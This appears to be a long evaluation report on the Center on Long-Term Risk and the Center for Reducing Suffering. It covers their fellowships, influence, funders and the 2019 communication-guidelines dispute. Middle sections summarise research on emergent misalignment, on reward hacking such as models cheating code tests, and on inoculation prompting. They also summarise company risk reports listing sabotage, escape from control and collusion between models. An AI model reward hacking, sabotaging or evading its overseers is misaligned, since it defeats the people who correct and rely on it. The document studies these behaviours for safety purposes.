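|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 67 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| 2021 | Not given | Not given | 14 | 2 |
| 2022 | Not given | Not given | 9 | 2 |
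| 2023 | 174 | 13 | 10 | None identified |
| 2024 | 219 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2025 | A record, but no figure | Not given | 4 | 2 |
| 2026 | Not given | Not given | 8 | Too early |

The list for 2020 has one more name than the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, which reports nine participants that year and two who deferred their fellowships until 2021. The extra name may be Hadrien Pouget's, since he is listed under 2020 but came in spring 2021.

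Competition has increased sharply. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made an offer to one applicant in six in 2020, one in 13 in 2023 and one in 22 in 2024. CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* (2025) warned applicants that staff expected to take only two to four people, and possibly none, because they had too few mentors, so the small group that year was not a sign of weak interest.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) miscounted its 2025 fellowship round. Its *2025 Plans*, from February 2025, called the round the fifth, and the annual review repeated this in December, but it was the sixth. Clifton had correctly called the 2023 round the fourth, and the programme's current page lists a round for every year from 2020 to 2026, so CLR hasn't dropped one from its record. The error was most likely a slip. New leaders had taken over a month before the plan appeared, and they may have counted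 on from "fourth" in the last annual review and forgotten the 2024 round. The error doesn't affect any of the figures, but anyone relying on the review would count one round too few.

The fellows' subjects have changed along with CLR's research. In 2026 six of the eight fellows worked on model personas, one on SPIs and one on s-risk macrostrategy, which is research on large-scale priorities. CLR had decided to take at most one person for macrostrategy. It also welcomed applicants who knew little about s-risks but wanted to do experiments on language models. This widens the pool of capable applicants, but more of them may later prefer a job in general AI safety.

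### Where former fellows went

CLR lists 57 fellows from the rounds up to 2025. At least 12 of them, or 21 per cent, later worked at CLR. The number may be slightly higher, because CLR reported three permanent hires after the 2021 round and only two are identifiable from its pages. Five of the 12 were still there in November 2026: Cook, DiGiovanni and Warncke as staff, and James Faville and Matthew Hampton as affiliates.

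The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *Summer Research Fellowship* page that most researchers it hired in the past four years were former fellows. But only two of its six current researchers, DiGiovanni and Warncke, came through the programme.

It is harder to find out about fellows who went elsewhere. The same page profiles seven fellows, three of whom took jobs at CLR, but CLR chose which ones to profile. A complete cohort, such as the nine fellows of 2022, is a fairer sample. Those nine have had four years to settle into careers, and CLR reported on some of them at the end of 2022.

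| Fellow | Last known work | Date of information | Mainly on s-risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Faville | Affiliate at CLR | November 2026 | Yes |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | Research and mentoring on SPIs | 2026 | Yes |
| Mia Taylor | Left CLR for Forethought; now a CLR trustee | 2025–26 | No |
| Hjalmar Wijk | ARC, an AI alignment research group | 2022 | No |
| David Udell | Shard theory, an approach to AI alignment | 2022 | No |
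| Sylvester Kollin | Two posts on decision theory from his fellowship | 2022 | Unknown |
| Alan Chan, Nisan Stiennon, Quratul Zainab | No later work given by CLR | None | Unknown |

At least two of the nine, or 22 per cent, were still working on s-risks in 2026. The information about Wijk and Udell is four years old, and there is none about four others. If all six had since taken up s-risk work, the share would be 89 per cent. That is very unlikely, but CLR could find the actual share by emailing all nine.

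Even a complete record of the jobs fellows took wouldn't show what the fellowship achieved. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) picks people who already have the skills and, often, a strong interest in s-risks, so some would have entered the field anyway. Others might have done equally useful work somewhere else. When a fellow takes a job at CLR, the gain is only the difference between that person and whoever would have been hired instead. In its 2022 review, CLR named four organizations that its fellows had moved on to, but admitted in a footnote that it had not systematically assessed how much difference it made to their careers.

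Fellows' ratings don't settle this either, because people can enjoy a summer programme that doesn't change their plans. In 2022, fellows gave the programme 4.8 out of 5 when CLR asked whether they were glad to have taken part.

A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place after the final interview. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so a lasting difference in their careers would be some evidence of an effect. CLR would have to combine several years of data, because with ten people in each group, a difference of two or three people could easily be due to chance. It would also have to include people who left AI safety altogether.

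### Affiliates and courses

In June 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) started a programme for research affiliates. According to CLR's *Research Affiliates Program*, affiliates receive a salary on one-year contracts and may work part-time or keep a post elsewhere. They set their own research focus and submit a report every quarter. Contracts can be renewed if both sides agree, depending on the quality of the affiliate's output.

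The programme restores some of the breadth that CLR gave up when it settled on two agendas. Faville studies AI conflict and interactions between agents that cannot affect each other. John Massey focuses particularly on challenging existing interventions, Hampton works on macrostrategy, and Niki Dupuis connects CLR's theories to concrete accounts of how advanced AI might arrive. After Clifton's departure, it makes sense to pay someone to look for flaws in the organization's plans, but it is not yet clear whether someone on a one-year contract will publish a damaging conclusion about their employer's main projects.

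CLR also ran its first course on SPIs, online, from 3 to 28 August 2026. Participants spent about five to seven hours a week on readings, exercises and discussion, and could ask DiGiovanni questions. In the last week they chose between conceptual and empirical work, and some could do a paid project afterwards. CLR intends to hire for the SPI agenda and planned to use the course to see who was suited to it, so the course will have worked if it leads to a second full-time SPI researcher.

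The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has a more general reading course, the CLR Fundamentals Program, which introduces the s-risks it considers most important. According to its *Work with us* page, CLR was accepting applications for the course until 16 November 2026, and it offers £5,000 to anyone who refers a person it then hires permanently and full-time. CLR evidently still finds it hard to recruit, even though hundreds of people apply for its fellowship.

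Mentors are scarce as well. In the first half of 2026 CLR's staff led three projects with 15 mentees in SPAR, an AI safety mentoring programme, and six persona fellows arrived that summer. That is a lot of supervision for an empirical team of four, one of whom joined only in June.

### Growth at the Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) grew in late 2025, when Ada Sevimli, Alistair Stewart, David Veldran and Zoe Roy-Stang joined Magnus Vinding, Tobias Baumann and Alistair Webster (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). When a reader asked how seven people could live on such a small budget, one of the founders replied that many worked part-time, for a total of about five full-time equivalents, and that he needed no regular salary.

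That is more than the three full-time equivalents in CRS's fundraising target that winter. If CRS kept to that target, it probably had about three full-time posts in late 2026, shared among more than three people. Hiring one or two researchers in AI or space governance, as it plans to do, would therefore change the organization considerably.

Baumann works at CRS and is a trustee of CLR. In 2021 he also became one of the managers of the CLR Fund. Staff have also moved between the two groups. For example, Winston Oswald-Drummond worked at CRS before he became CLR's community manager in late 2023.

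Baumann's two roles let him warn each group when it is about to duplicate the other's work. He also votes on who leads CLR while helping to run CRS, which seeks money from many of the same donors. CLR has six trustees, so he can't decide anything alone, and its policy on conflicts of interest should cover grants to CRS or its staff. But a donor who splits a gift between CLR and CRS to get two independent judgements about s-risks will rely on Baumann's judgement in both.

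## Where their ideas and institutions have been taken up

A donor who wants an outside judgement of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) can look at who else uses their ideas. If an AI company changes how it trains its models because of a charity's paper, that is better evidence than praise from a trustee. But CLR did much of its best-known work alongside other groups, so it is easy to give CLR too much or too little credit.

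What matters is counterfactual influence, the difference an organization made compared with what would have happened without it. An assessor can trace it in five steps:

1. Name the idea precisely. "Safer AI" is too vague to trace. "Asking for a bad trait during training so that the model shows it less afterwards" is narrow enough.
2. Find the earliest statement of the idea, including blog posts, and find out who employed the writer at the time.
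3. Look for later users who share no staff, funders or board members with the organization.
4. Check whether they cite it, and whether they cite it for the idea they use or only as background reading.
5. Ask whether they would have reached the idea anyway, and how much later.

80,000 Hours credits CRS with dividing s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones, though both organizations belong to the effective altruism movement. Someone else could easily have sorted the risks by cause, so CRS probably gave readers a clearer explanation without changing what many of them did.

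### Emergent misalignment

Other laboratories quickly followed up the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other contexts. Four months after the first preprint, OpenAI researchers published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They credited Betley and colleagues with the discovery and produced the same effect in more kinds of model, including reasoning models trained with rewards. They compared the models' internal activity before and after training using sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into separate features. One feature, which they called a toxic persona, controlled the misbehaviour most strongly and could be used to predict whether a model would show it. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

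Anthropic studied what it calls natural emergent misalignment, which grows out of reward hacking during training. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes the resulting model. The model sometimes behaved unacceptably, but its bad behaviour varied between settings, and Anthropic concluded that it had a general tendency to misbehave and no coherent goal. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, lists emergent misalignment among the possible sources of danger in its models and links to the original paper.

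University researchers have looked for the causes of emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn studied four open models. By strengthening single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity before the harmful training to predict how well it would score on particular questions afterwards. None of the learning schedules they tried on one dataset clearly improved the model's behaviour while teaching the narrow task equally well.

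These studies leave little doubt that the discovery mattered to AI safety, but how much credit the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) deserves is harder to say. CLR's research list shows that eight people wrote the first paper. The clearest link is Niels Warncke, who was a CLR fellow in 2024 and now works there. Daniel Tan became a fellow in the summer of 2025, after the preprint came out, and Martín Soto seems to have been one in 2023. Dividing credit equally among the eight gives CLR one-eighth if only Warncke counts and three-eighths if all three do. The version in *Nature* has nine authors, so the shares fall to one-ninth and one-third. The higher figures are hard to defend, because a summer fellowship doesn't entitle CLR to credit for work that someone did before it or long after it.

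Equal shares are also a poor guide to counterfactual influence, because the differences people make, unlike shares of credit, don't have to add up to 100 per cent. If two people carry a piano that neither could lift alone, each made all the difference, but if ten people carry it and any nine would have been enough, none of them made any. An assessor therefore needs to know what the paper would have lacked without Warncke, and whether he would have worked on it without CLR. An assessor could start with the statement of who did what, which *Nature* requires, and then ask the co-authors for more detail.

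Someone would probably have noticed the effect before long anyway, because developers often train models on narrow data, so it makes sense to measure the contribution by how much sooner the discovery came. Suppose the paper brought it forward by a year and CLR deserves an eighth of the credit. CLR's share is then about six weeks. The year is a guess and the eighth is crude, but having an important result six weeks earlier may still be worth a lot compared with one researcher's salary.

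CLR has a stronger claim to some of the later work. Mia Taylor was at CLR when she led the study of reward hacking on harmless tasks, and Anders Woodruff, a 2025 fellow, is the only author of the post on unpopular tastes. Taylor and her co-authors wanted someone to repeat their work with more realistic training, and Anthropic's study did something close to that. But Anthropic may not have been responding to them. Its study came out later the same year, and research on that scale can take many months, so Anthropic may have started first.

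### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is the idea from CLR's research that has come closest to everyday use. Two teams discovered it simultaneously and published papers under the same main title in October 2025. Tan and colleagues' paper has seven authors, six of whom did the work at CLR and listed it as an affiliation. The other paper, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), came from researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme, the safety group Redwood Research and other organizations.

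Wichers and colleagues trained small open models on flawed data. In one experiment, every example was code that cheated to pass the visible test. The researchers added an instruction asking for code that works only on that test, trained the model, and then removed the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had apparently learned to follow the format and write valid code without learning to cheat.

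They also found that developers can choose the instruction by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour in the original model and picking one of the strongest. In four of the five cases they tested, this measure correlated with the later protection, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the original model followed none of the instructions, so the method could not rank them.

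The team reported weaknesses in the technique. In the experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" at the start of an instruction made it much less effective. Two of the six models they tested also became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

The table compares the two papers.

| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour | Emergent misalignment, hidden triggers, traits that pass between models through unrelated data | Cheating on code tests, flattery, toxic replies, reliance on a misleading pattern |
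| Main models | GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 | Qwen 2, Mixtral, Llama 3 and Gemma |
| Learning of useful skills | Not a main focus | Measured in each experiment |
| Advice on the instruction | It has to describe the behaviour | Prefer one that strongly brings out the behaviour |
| Explanation | Training changes a model less when the data surprises it less | A possible mathematical account |
| Reinforcement learning | Not tested | Not tested |

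If CLR's team had never existed, another team would still have published the basic method that month, so CLR's counterfactual influence on the method is small, even though its researchers found it independently. The same is true of the other team, since CLR would have published without them. A donor could claim credit for only what their team added, unless they had funded both teams and could claim the whole discovery.

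CLR's team added the evidence on emergent misalignment and hidden triggers, and the experiments that explain why the wording matters. It also supplied the name, which Tan suggested after the two teams discovered they were testing the same idea, according to Wichers and colleagues' acknowledgements. Evidence from two teams using different models and data is more convincing than evidence from one, so both contributions have some value even if neither was indispensable.

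Both teams also had predecessors. Tan and colleagues point out that inoculation explains why, in the original study, requesting insecure code for teaching purposes had prevented emergent misalignment. They also cite earlier work in which researchers pushed a model towards a bad trait during training so that it would not absorb the trait. A third group, which they cite too, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning at about the same time. With so many people close to the idea, it seems unlikely that it would have been delayed for long without CLR.

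Anthropic uses inoculation prompting in training the models it sells. In its February 2026 report, it says that it applied the method in its "highest-risk settings" to manage reward hacking in Claude Opus 4.6. According to a footnote, Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, score its training tasks from 0 to 100 for how far they might encourage a model to seek power. None of the tasks it managed to score got more than 18, and the highest scores went to mathematics problems with an inoculation prompt. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the method a "backup mitigation". It also checked the tasks before training and monitored the model's behaviour during training. Neither document shows how much the inoculation prompts contributed to the result.

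Anthropic attributes the method to its own study of natural emergent misalignment, and the links in that passage lead to the company's own pages, as one would expect if the method had reached its production teams through colleagues. Two of those colleagues co-wrote the paper by Wichers et al. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) may still have had more influence than the links suggest, because the research teams knew about each other's work. One of the two Anthropic co-authors, Samuel Marks, commented on the paper by Tan's team. CLR describes the relationship fairly in its 2025 review, where it refers to "concurrent and follow-up work by Anthropic" and doesn't claim that the company took the idea from CLR.

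Later papers often cite both teams. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites them in a single reference, which is accurate but doesn't show how much credit each team deserves. Users can bring an unwanted trait back by typing words like those in the inoculation prompt. To prevent this, the researchers replace the prompt with an invented token, which they train on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. They then remove the token from the finished model so that nobody can type it.

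*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) provides some of the evidence on reinforcement learning that both original papers lacked. In an experiment where models learned two tasks at once, ordinary inoculation prompting worked better than the researchers' new method. When they added a set of instructions to every test question, misalignment rose sharply in models with no protection and hardly at all in those with inoculation prompts. The researchers stopped every run after a fixed number of steps, and they warn that this skews the results from the end of training.

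The LessWrong post *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes a test of the method on more realistic examples of reward hacking, which had caused deeper misalignment than the usual datasets. None of the prompts produced a clean reduction. These results were originally meant for the inoculation prompting paper, so the post is not an independent check, but it should make readers more cautious about the paper's clean results. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, which then reappears in certain contexts. It cites the correction by Maxime Riché and Warncke, who had warned that a fixed prompt can make inoculation look better than it is. CLR may deserve more credit for this warning than for the method, since no other team seems to have published the warning at the same time.

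### Cooperative AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published its agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems in January 2020, at least a year before the Cooperative AI Foundation began. The foundation now supports research on closely related questions. These dates don't establish that CLR started the field, since economists and computer scientists had studied bargaining and programs that can read each other's code long before 2020. In a 2021 abstract on CLR's research list, its researchers wrote that cooperation between agents with partly conflicting interests had recently received "considerable attention". They presented that paper at a workshop on cooperative AI, so they took part in the young field while others were also building it.

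The two organizations are more clearly linked by money and people. Macroscopic Ventures, which shares a founder with CLR, has funded both, and Jesse Clifton sits on both boards. The foundation has also paid for research at CLR, including part of the work on inoculation prompting by Tan and colleagues. CLR's founders and researchers may therefore have done a good deal to bring money into cooperative AI. But because of these ties, a grant from the foundation to CLR is weak evidence that an independent body values CLR's ideas.

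The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has a similar connection to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). According to CLR, the lab's assistant director, Caspar Oesterheld, worked there from 2016 to 2018 and still mentors its fellows. He studies how AI systems can cooperate and avoid conflict in situations where they could all gain or all lose. He invented surrogate goals, the idea behind safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and brought it with him to the lab. CLR can reasonably claim credit for supporting his early work on the idea, when few other employers would have paid for research on threats between future AI systems, but not for everything the lab does.

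An assessor could estimate how far the rest of the field relies on CLR by counting citations in a set of papers that CLR didn't choose, such as all those funded by the foundation's grants or all those from one year's workshop. The assessor would find the papers that cite the 2020 agenda or a paper on SPIs, remove those by current or former CLR researchers, and read the relevant passages in the rest. If 12 of 100 papers cite this work, seven of the 12 have a CLR author, and three of the other five mention it only in a list of related reading, then two papers show independent use.

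This is also the case where influence on AI safety and influence on s-risks overlap most. An AI system that bargains well might avoid a catastrophic threat as well as a failed business deal. But the foundation wants AI to cooperate for everyone's benefit, and much useful work on that goal, such as helping AI assistants schedule meetings, has little to do with extreme suffering. A donor could count only the field's projects on threats, spite or irreversible commitments as influence on s-risks.

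### Forecasting

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, while he worked at CLR, and later led *AI 2027*, a much more widely read scenario of rapid progress in AI. The two are clearly connected, since both describe the future as a dated sequence of events. CLR's role in *AI 2027* is much less clear, because Kokotajlo had left CLR three years before the scenario came out in 2025.

He wrote the earlier piece for the Vignettes Workshop. In the introduction, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) quotes on its research list, he says he wanted to avoid working backwards from a chosen ending, as most stories about the future do. He published the part covering the years up to 2026 first so that readers could comment before he continued. He also mentions that people had found the researcher Paul Christiano's earlier stories of AI disaster helpful. The workshop and Christiano's stories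 also influenced the piece, and CLR shouldn't get credit for them merely because it was paying his salary.

In such a case, an employer mostly contributes time and freedom. CLR gave Kokotajlo wide authority over his research and let him devote much of it to when advanced AI would arrive, a question with only an indirect bearing on suffering. Many organizations would have expected him to keep closer to their main subject. But he might have found a way to write *What 2026 looks like* without CLR, perhaps a little later or in less detail, since he had published his own ideas before he joined and OpenAI hired him within months of the piece's publication.

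The best evidence would be his own account of what he would have done in 2020 and 2021 without the job, and of which CLR colleagues changed how he forecasts. An assessor could also compare his writing from before, during and after his time there. Accurate predictions for 2026 would show that CLR had employed a good forecaster, but he might have been just as good elsewhere.

Kokotajlo's public success counts as influence on s-risks only if it changed what someone does about them. For example, better forecasts of AI could help the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) decide how quickly it has to act. CLR still lists him as an adviser and says he continues to work with its staff on commitment races and cooperation between AI systems. For a donor who cares mainly about s-risks, this work is more relevant than his public success, but it is harder to see from outside.

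### Do companies plan for suffering risks?

A company can use a technique from CLR without sharing CLR's concern about s-risks. Anthropic uses inoculation prompting against reward hacking and the misbehaviour that may follow from it. To reduce s-risks, the technique would also have to make models less inclined to want others to suffer, and this effect would have to last through later training and into much more powerful systems. Nobody has shown that it does either. Anthropic described its experimental model as generally badly behaved, without a coherent goal, which suggests that the company's present problem differs from the one CLR fears most.

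The same two Anthropic documents show which dangers the company was planning for in early 2026. The February report lists eight ways a model might help bring about a catastrophe, including doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, escaping the company's control and manipulating government decisions. None of these eight, and none of the six in the April update, involves threats or failed bargains between AI systems. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic neglects the subject, because both documents are about models undermining the organization that uses them, and a conflict between rival systems would fall outside that scope.

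Both documents also have a section on why the model has had little opportunity for collusion. CLR's researchers want AI systems to be able to make reliable agreements with each other, but a safety team may worry that such systems could also agree to deceive the people who supervise them. Anyone who proposes SPIs to a company will need to address this worry.

An assessor would do better to look for CLR's ideas in model specifications, which set out how companies want their models to behave, and in governments' assessments of the risks from AI. The search should cover "suffering", "extortion" and "irreversible commitments" as well as "s-risk" and "safe Pareto improvement", since a company might adopt an idea without its name. An assessor who finds a match would still need to check whether the idea came from CLR. For example, a rule that a model must consult its operator before making a binding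 threat would suit CLR very well, but a company's lawyers could easily have thought of it.

Influence through private conversations may leave no written record. In its plans for 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said that it would seek comments on its SPI proposals from contacts at AI companies, and that its new community coordinator would work with supporters who have connections there. CLR could make this influence easier to check by keeping a dated record of each proposal, who received it and what they did next. If the recipients wanted privacy, CLR could show the record to a grantmaker in confidence, and the grantmaker could ask the recipients whether they would have done the same without CLR.

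## What grantmakers, reviewers and critics have concluded

Nobody appears to have published a full independent evaluation of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) or the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), like the detailed investigations that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes on health charities. Donors to s-risk groups have only one funder's reasons for one grant, short entries in surveys of AI safety, and a long critique by a former colleague. Nearly all of this concerns CLR. People have reviewed and endorsed CRS's books, but hardly anyone outside CRS has assessed the organization itself.

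### The judgements so far

The most informative assessment came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In July 2019 it recommended a two-year, $1 million grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), then CLR's parent. Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering and liked some of EAF's projects without reservation, but had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work to date. Its staff thought such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless it was communicated carefully. They hoped the grant would encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasize goals that people with different values share.

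Open Philanthropy classed this as support for the effective altruism community and did not discuss any particular piece of research in its published reasons. The grant therefore shows that a sceptical funder thought EAF worth supporting and influencing, but it is little evidence of the quality of the papers. It also predates CLR's agenda on AI conflict and all its work on language models. The judgement was not independent of EAF, whose staff reviewed the text before publication. One of the two grant investigators, Nick Beckstead, was also working with EAF on communication guidelines that year.

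The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) among its donors, but the list doesn't show which projects each funder liked or whether that funder would give again.

Larks, a pseudonymous writer, reviewed AI safety organizations every year from 2016 for people deciding where to donate. The introduction to *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (2019) compares this role to GiveWell's and to a securities analyst's, but Larks's method was much less formal. Larks subjectively weighed each group's output against the resources it had used, and admitted to having failed to "reduce charity selection to a science".

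By the end of 2021, Larks thought suffering-focused ethics was misguided but that CLR approached it thoughtfully. He summarized several of CLR's papers and raised a doubt about the original one on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). The people who send representatives to bargain seemed to need so much skill that he wondered why they would need representatives at all. One plausible answer is that someone may understand a negotiation well enough to set limits on it but be unable to conduct it at the speed of an AI system. Still, it was a good question from someone who had read the paper and did not share CLR's values. Larks later stopped writing these reviews because they had become a lot of work and he couldn't tell how many people they helped. His pseudonym makes it hard for readers to check whether he has ties to the groups he judged.

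In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shares what he learned about charities in SFF's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds. He also includes some groups that applied to neither round. Because the guide was already very long, he set a higher bar for inclusion than the year before, so leaving a group out is not a verdict against it. An entry is one well-informed person's opinion, and for any group that SFF funds, that opinion is not fully independent of the grant.

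Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, lists CLR's research and field building among the programmes on its website. It presents the reasons for the work as CLR's beliefs, so donors shouldn't treat the listing as an evaluation.

The 21 researchers who attended a May 2019 workshop on preventing "disvalue" from AI, from organizations including OpenAI and DeepMind, were more favourable. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) reported that they rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and thought attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing. They were knowledgeable and had other demands on their time, but EAF chose the guests and collected the ratings, and people who didn't expect the workshop to be useful had probably stayed away.

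Other recommenders also have ties to these organizations. Brian Tomasik knows the field better than almost anyone, but he helped to found CLR and advises CRS. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, is less closely connected, but EAF's staff commented on some of its main content in 2019. A donor can learn from their arguments but shouldn't treat their recommendations as independent.

### Research that outsiders cannot read

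An outside reviewer can judge only what the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) publishes, and much of its thinking has stayed private. In 2019, its researchers circulated nine internal articles and working papers to people who attended their workshops. CLR has not published its experiments on whether competitive games make models spiteful, and it wrote in its 2025 review that much of its research on when to intervene "remains non-public".

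There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed study of which threats work best could help someone who wants to make threats, and a company could train its models on a private test instead of using it to check them. EAF also worried that bleak descriptions of the future might lead some readers to violent conclusions. Its managers advised writers to share sensitive material privately with other researchers, which they thought kept many of the benefits without the risks.

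Other papers probably stay private for ordinary reasons, such as being unfinished. The Effective Altruism Foundation listed research output among its mistakes of 2019, saying that its staff were satisfied with their internal drafts but had written up less than they had planned, even for sharing with peers. If an organization uses "internal" both for unfinished drafts and for papers it considers too dangerous to publish, outsiders can't tell which kind a paper is.

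A donor could ask CLR for a list of its unpublished work that gives each item's date, a one-line description and the reason for withholding it. CLR could also let two or three independent specialists read the sensitive papers in confidence and publish a short opinion on the papers' quality. Neither step would reveal anything dangerous, and both would help donors decide whether the private research is worth funding.

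In November 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) promised on its transparency page to be "as transparent as possible about its activities". By October 2026, CLR had removed that sentence. It may have done so only to shorten the page, which still links to budgets and reviews, but it could easily restore the promise and explain what it keeps private.

### The communication guidelines

The most serious accusation against the group concerns what it encouraged other people not to write. In 2019, four managers and researchers at EAF prepared guidelines for people who discuss s-risks in public. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, were worried about readers who hold three beliefs at once:

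- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- People should do whatever they think leads to the best outcome, even against common sense and the views of most others.
- People should take their ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Such a reader might decide to bring about human extinction. Vollmer and colleagues rejected violence outright and thought an attempt would probably fail or backfire, leaving more suffering. They wanted fewer people to hold all three beliefs. Because the third is central to effective altruism, they chose to discourage the second and promote the first less.

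Beckstead, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), a matching document for organizations that mainly want to prevent extinction. The table compares the two documents.

| | EAF's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | People who write from a suffering-focused perspective | People who write about longtermism and extinction |
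| Main request | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks, in general without mentioning how the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that humanity could survive and the future still contain great suffering |
| Treatment of the other side | Include some of the best arguments against pessimistic positions | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject |
| If cooperation conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |
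| Date of this version | 10 September 2019 | 3 July 2019 |

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019) disclosed both documents in an essay that October. He argued that the two organizations had made a private deal to suppress pessimistic views about ethics. He had received the guidelines on 18 July 2019, the month of the grant, with a message from Stefan Torges, then co-director of EAF, who wrote that "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". Knutsson also reported being told, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

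Two incidents made Knutsson more suspicious. Torges asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of a paper that a journal had already accepted, but dropped the matter when Knutsson refused. Jonas Vollmer told Knutsson that he might have discouraged someone from posting online about the paper's argument if the person had framed it in terms of destroying the world.

Knutsson had worked as a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, as CLR was then called, and ended his affiliation over this dispute, so he had both access to evidence and a personal stake. In his paper, he argued against the kind of moral view that Beckstead defends. He acknowledged that he didn't have conclusive evidence for everything in the essay.

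The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) confirmed some of his account. In December 2019, it wrote that it had developed the guidelines with Beckstead and expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, citing Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. Spread over two years, the grant came to about half of EAF's planned 2020 budget per year. A group that relies this heavily on one funder has a strong reason to please it, even without stated conditions.

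Whether the grant had an explicit condition remains unknown. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with a manager at EAF that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines. When he asked Open Philanthropy, it replied that it had nothing to add to its grant page. He also asked Torges whether Beckstead had requested citations of his own dissertation, which EAF's document suggests as reading. Torges answered that he couldn't share more information and, a few days later, that EAF was not interested in discussing the issue with Knutsson. These refusals don't prove the charge, though the organizations could have settled the matter by answering.

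Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the real motive. Critics of classical utilitarianism have long objected that it could justify killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings, so he thought its defenders should worry about their own readers too. Beckstead did address that danger, warning that naive consequentialism could lead to real harm and telling his own side to mention moral uncertainty and other ideas that counter extremism.

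The exchange was still uneven. Beckstead asked optimists to mention disasters that were already terrible by their own standards, while EAF asked pessimists to present arguments against their own values, which were already unpopular in the field. In return, EAF gained a chance to comment on Toby Ord's book about existential risk and on material from 80,000 Hours, and it expected more outside experts to contribute to its research. The arrangement was reasonable for people who mainly wanted others to work on s-risks, but poor for people who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics.

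EAF's managers admitted that they should have asked more people for comments and published the full guidelines sooner. They published them that December. The request is still a problem even with the guidelines public, because EAF wanted them to cover scholarly work as well as blogs and talks, and a scholar who leaves out a conclusion for strategic reasons makes the literature less reliable. Torges's messages to Knutsson indicate that the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, had reservations about endorsing the guidelines, and Beckstead's list of supporters doesn't include it.

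Nobody has measured how many people changed or withheld something because of the guidelines. CRS, founded the following year, openly publishes moral arguments for giving priority to suffering, so public discussion of the subject did not stop. EAF planned to review the guidelines' benefits and drawbacks at the end of 2020. Anyone who accepts a job or grant from CLR should ask whether it still expects them to follow any version of the guidelines.

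### When trying to help could cause harm

An s-risk organization that gives AI companies bad advice could not only waste money but also increase the suffering it wants to prevent. CLR's staff take this possibility seriously. Taylor wrote in 2025 that many intuitive approaches to reducing s-risks backfire.

One example is a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI system human values. A system that valued conscious beings but had a flawed idea of what is good for them might create vast numbers of them in terrible conditions, whereas one that cared nothing for them might kill everyone for their resources and create no new minds. Partial progress on alignment could therefore reduce the risk of extinction while making an s-risk more likely. In 2019 EAF counted near misses among the very important topics that its agenda on AI conflict left out.

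The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began work on what it calls strategic readiness to deal with such problems. Its staff want to know which actions reduce s-risks robustly, meaning that they still look beneficial after allowing for side effects and deep uncertainty. They also want to know when to act, because a measure that would be harmful today might be safe after AI companies or governments have changed. CLR planned to look for ways its work on personas and SPIs could backfire, and to watch for events that would signal it was time to intervene.

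The earlier work on spite gives an idea of how this might proceed. The steps below are an illustration, not CLR's published procedure:

1. Start from a known danger, such as opponents making harsher demands once they can tell that a system has become less spiteful.
2. Decide what to watch. If companies started to let rivals inspect their systems, the danger would grow.
3. Choose whether to act now, wait, or combine the change with another one, such as a firm policy against giving in to threats.

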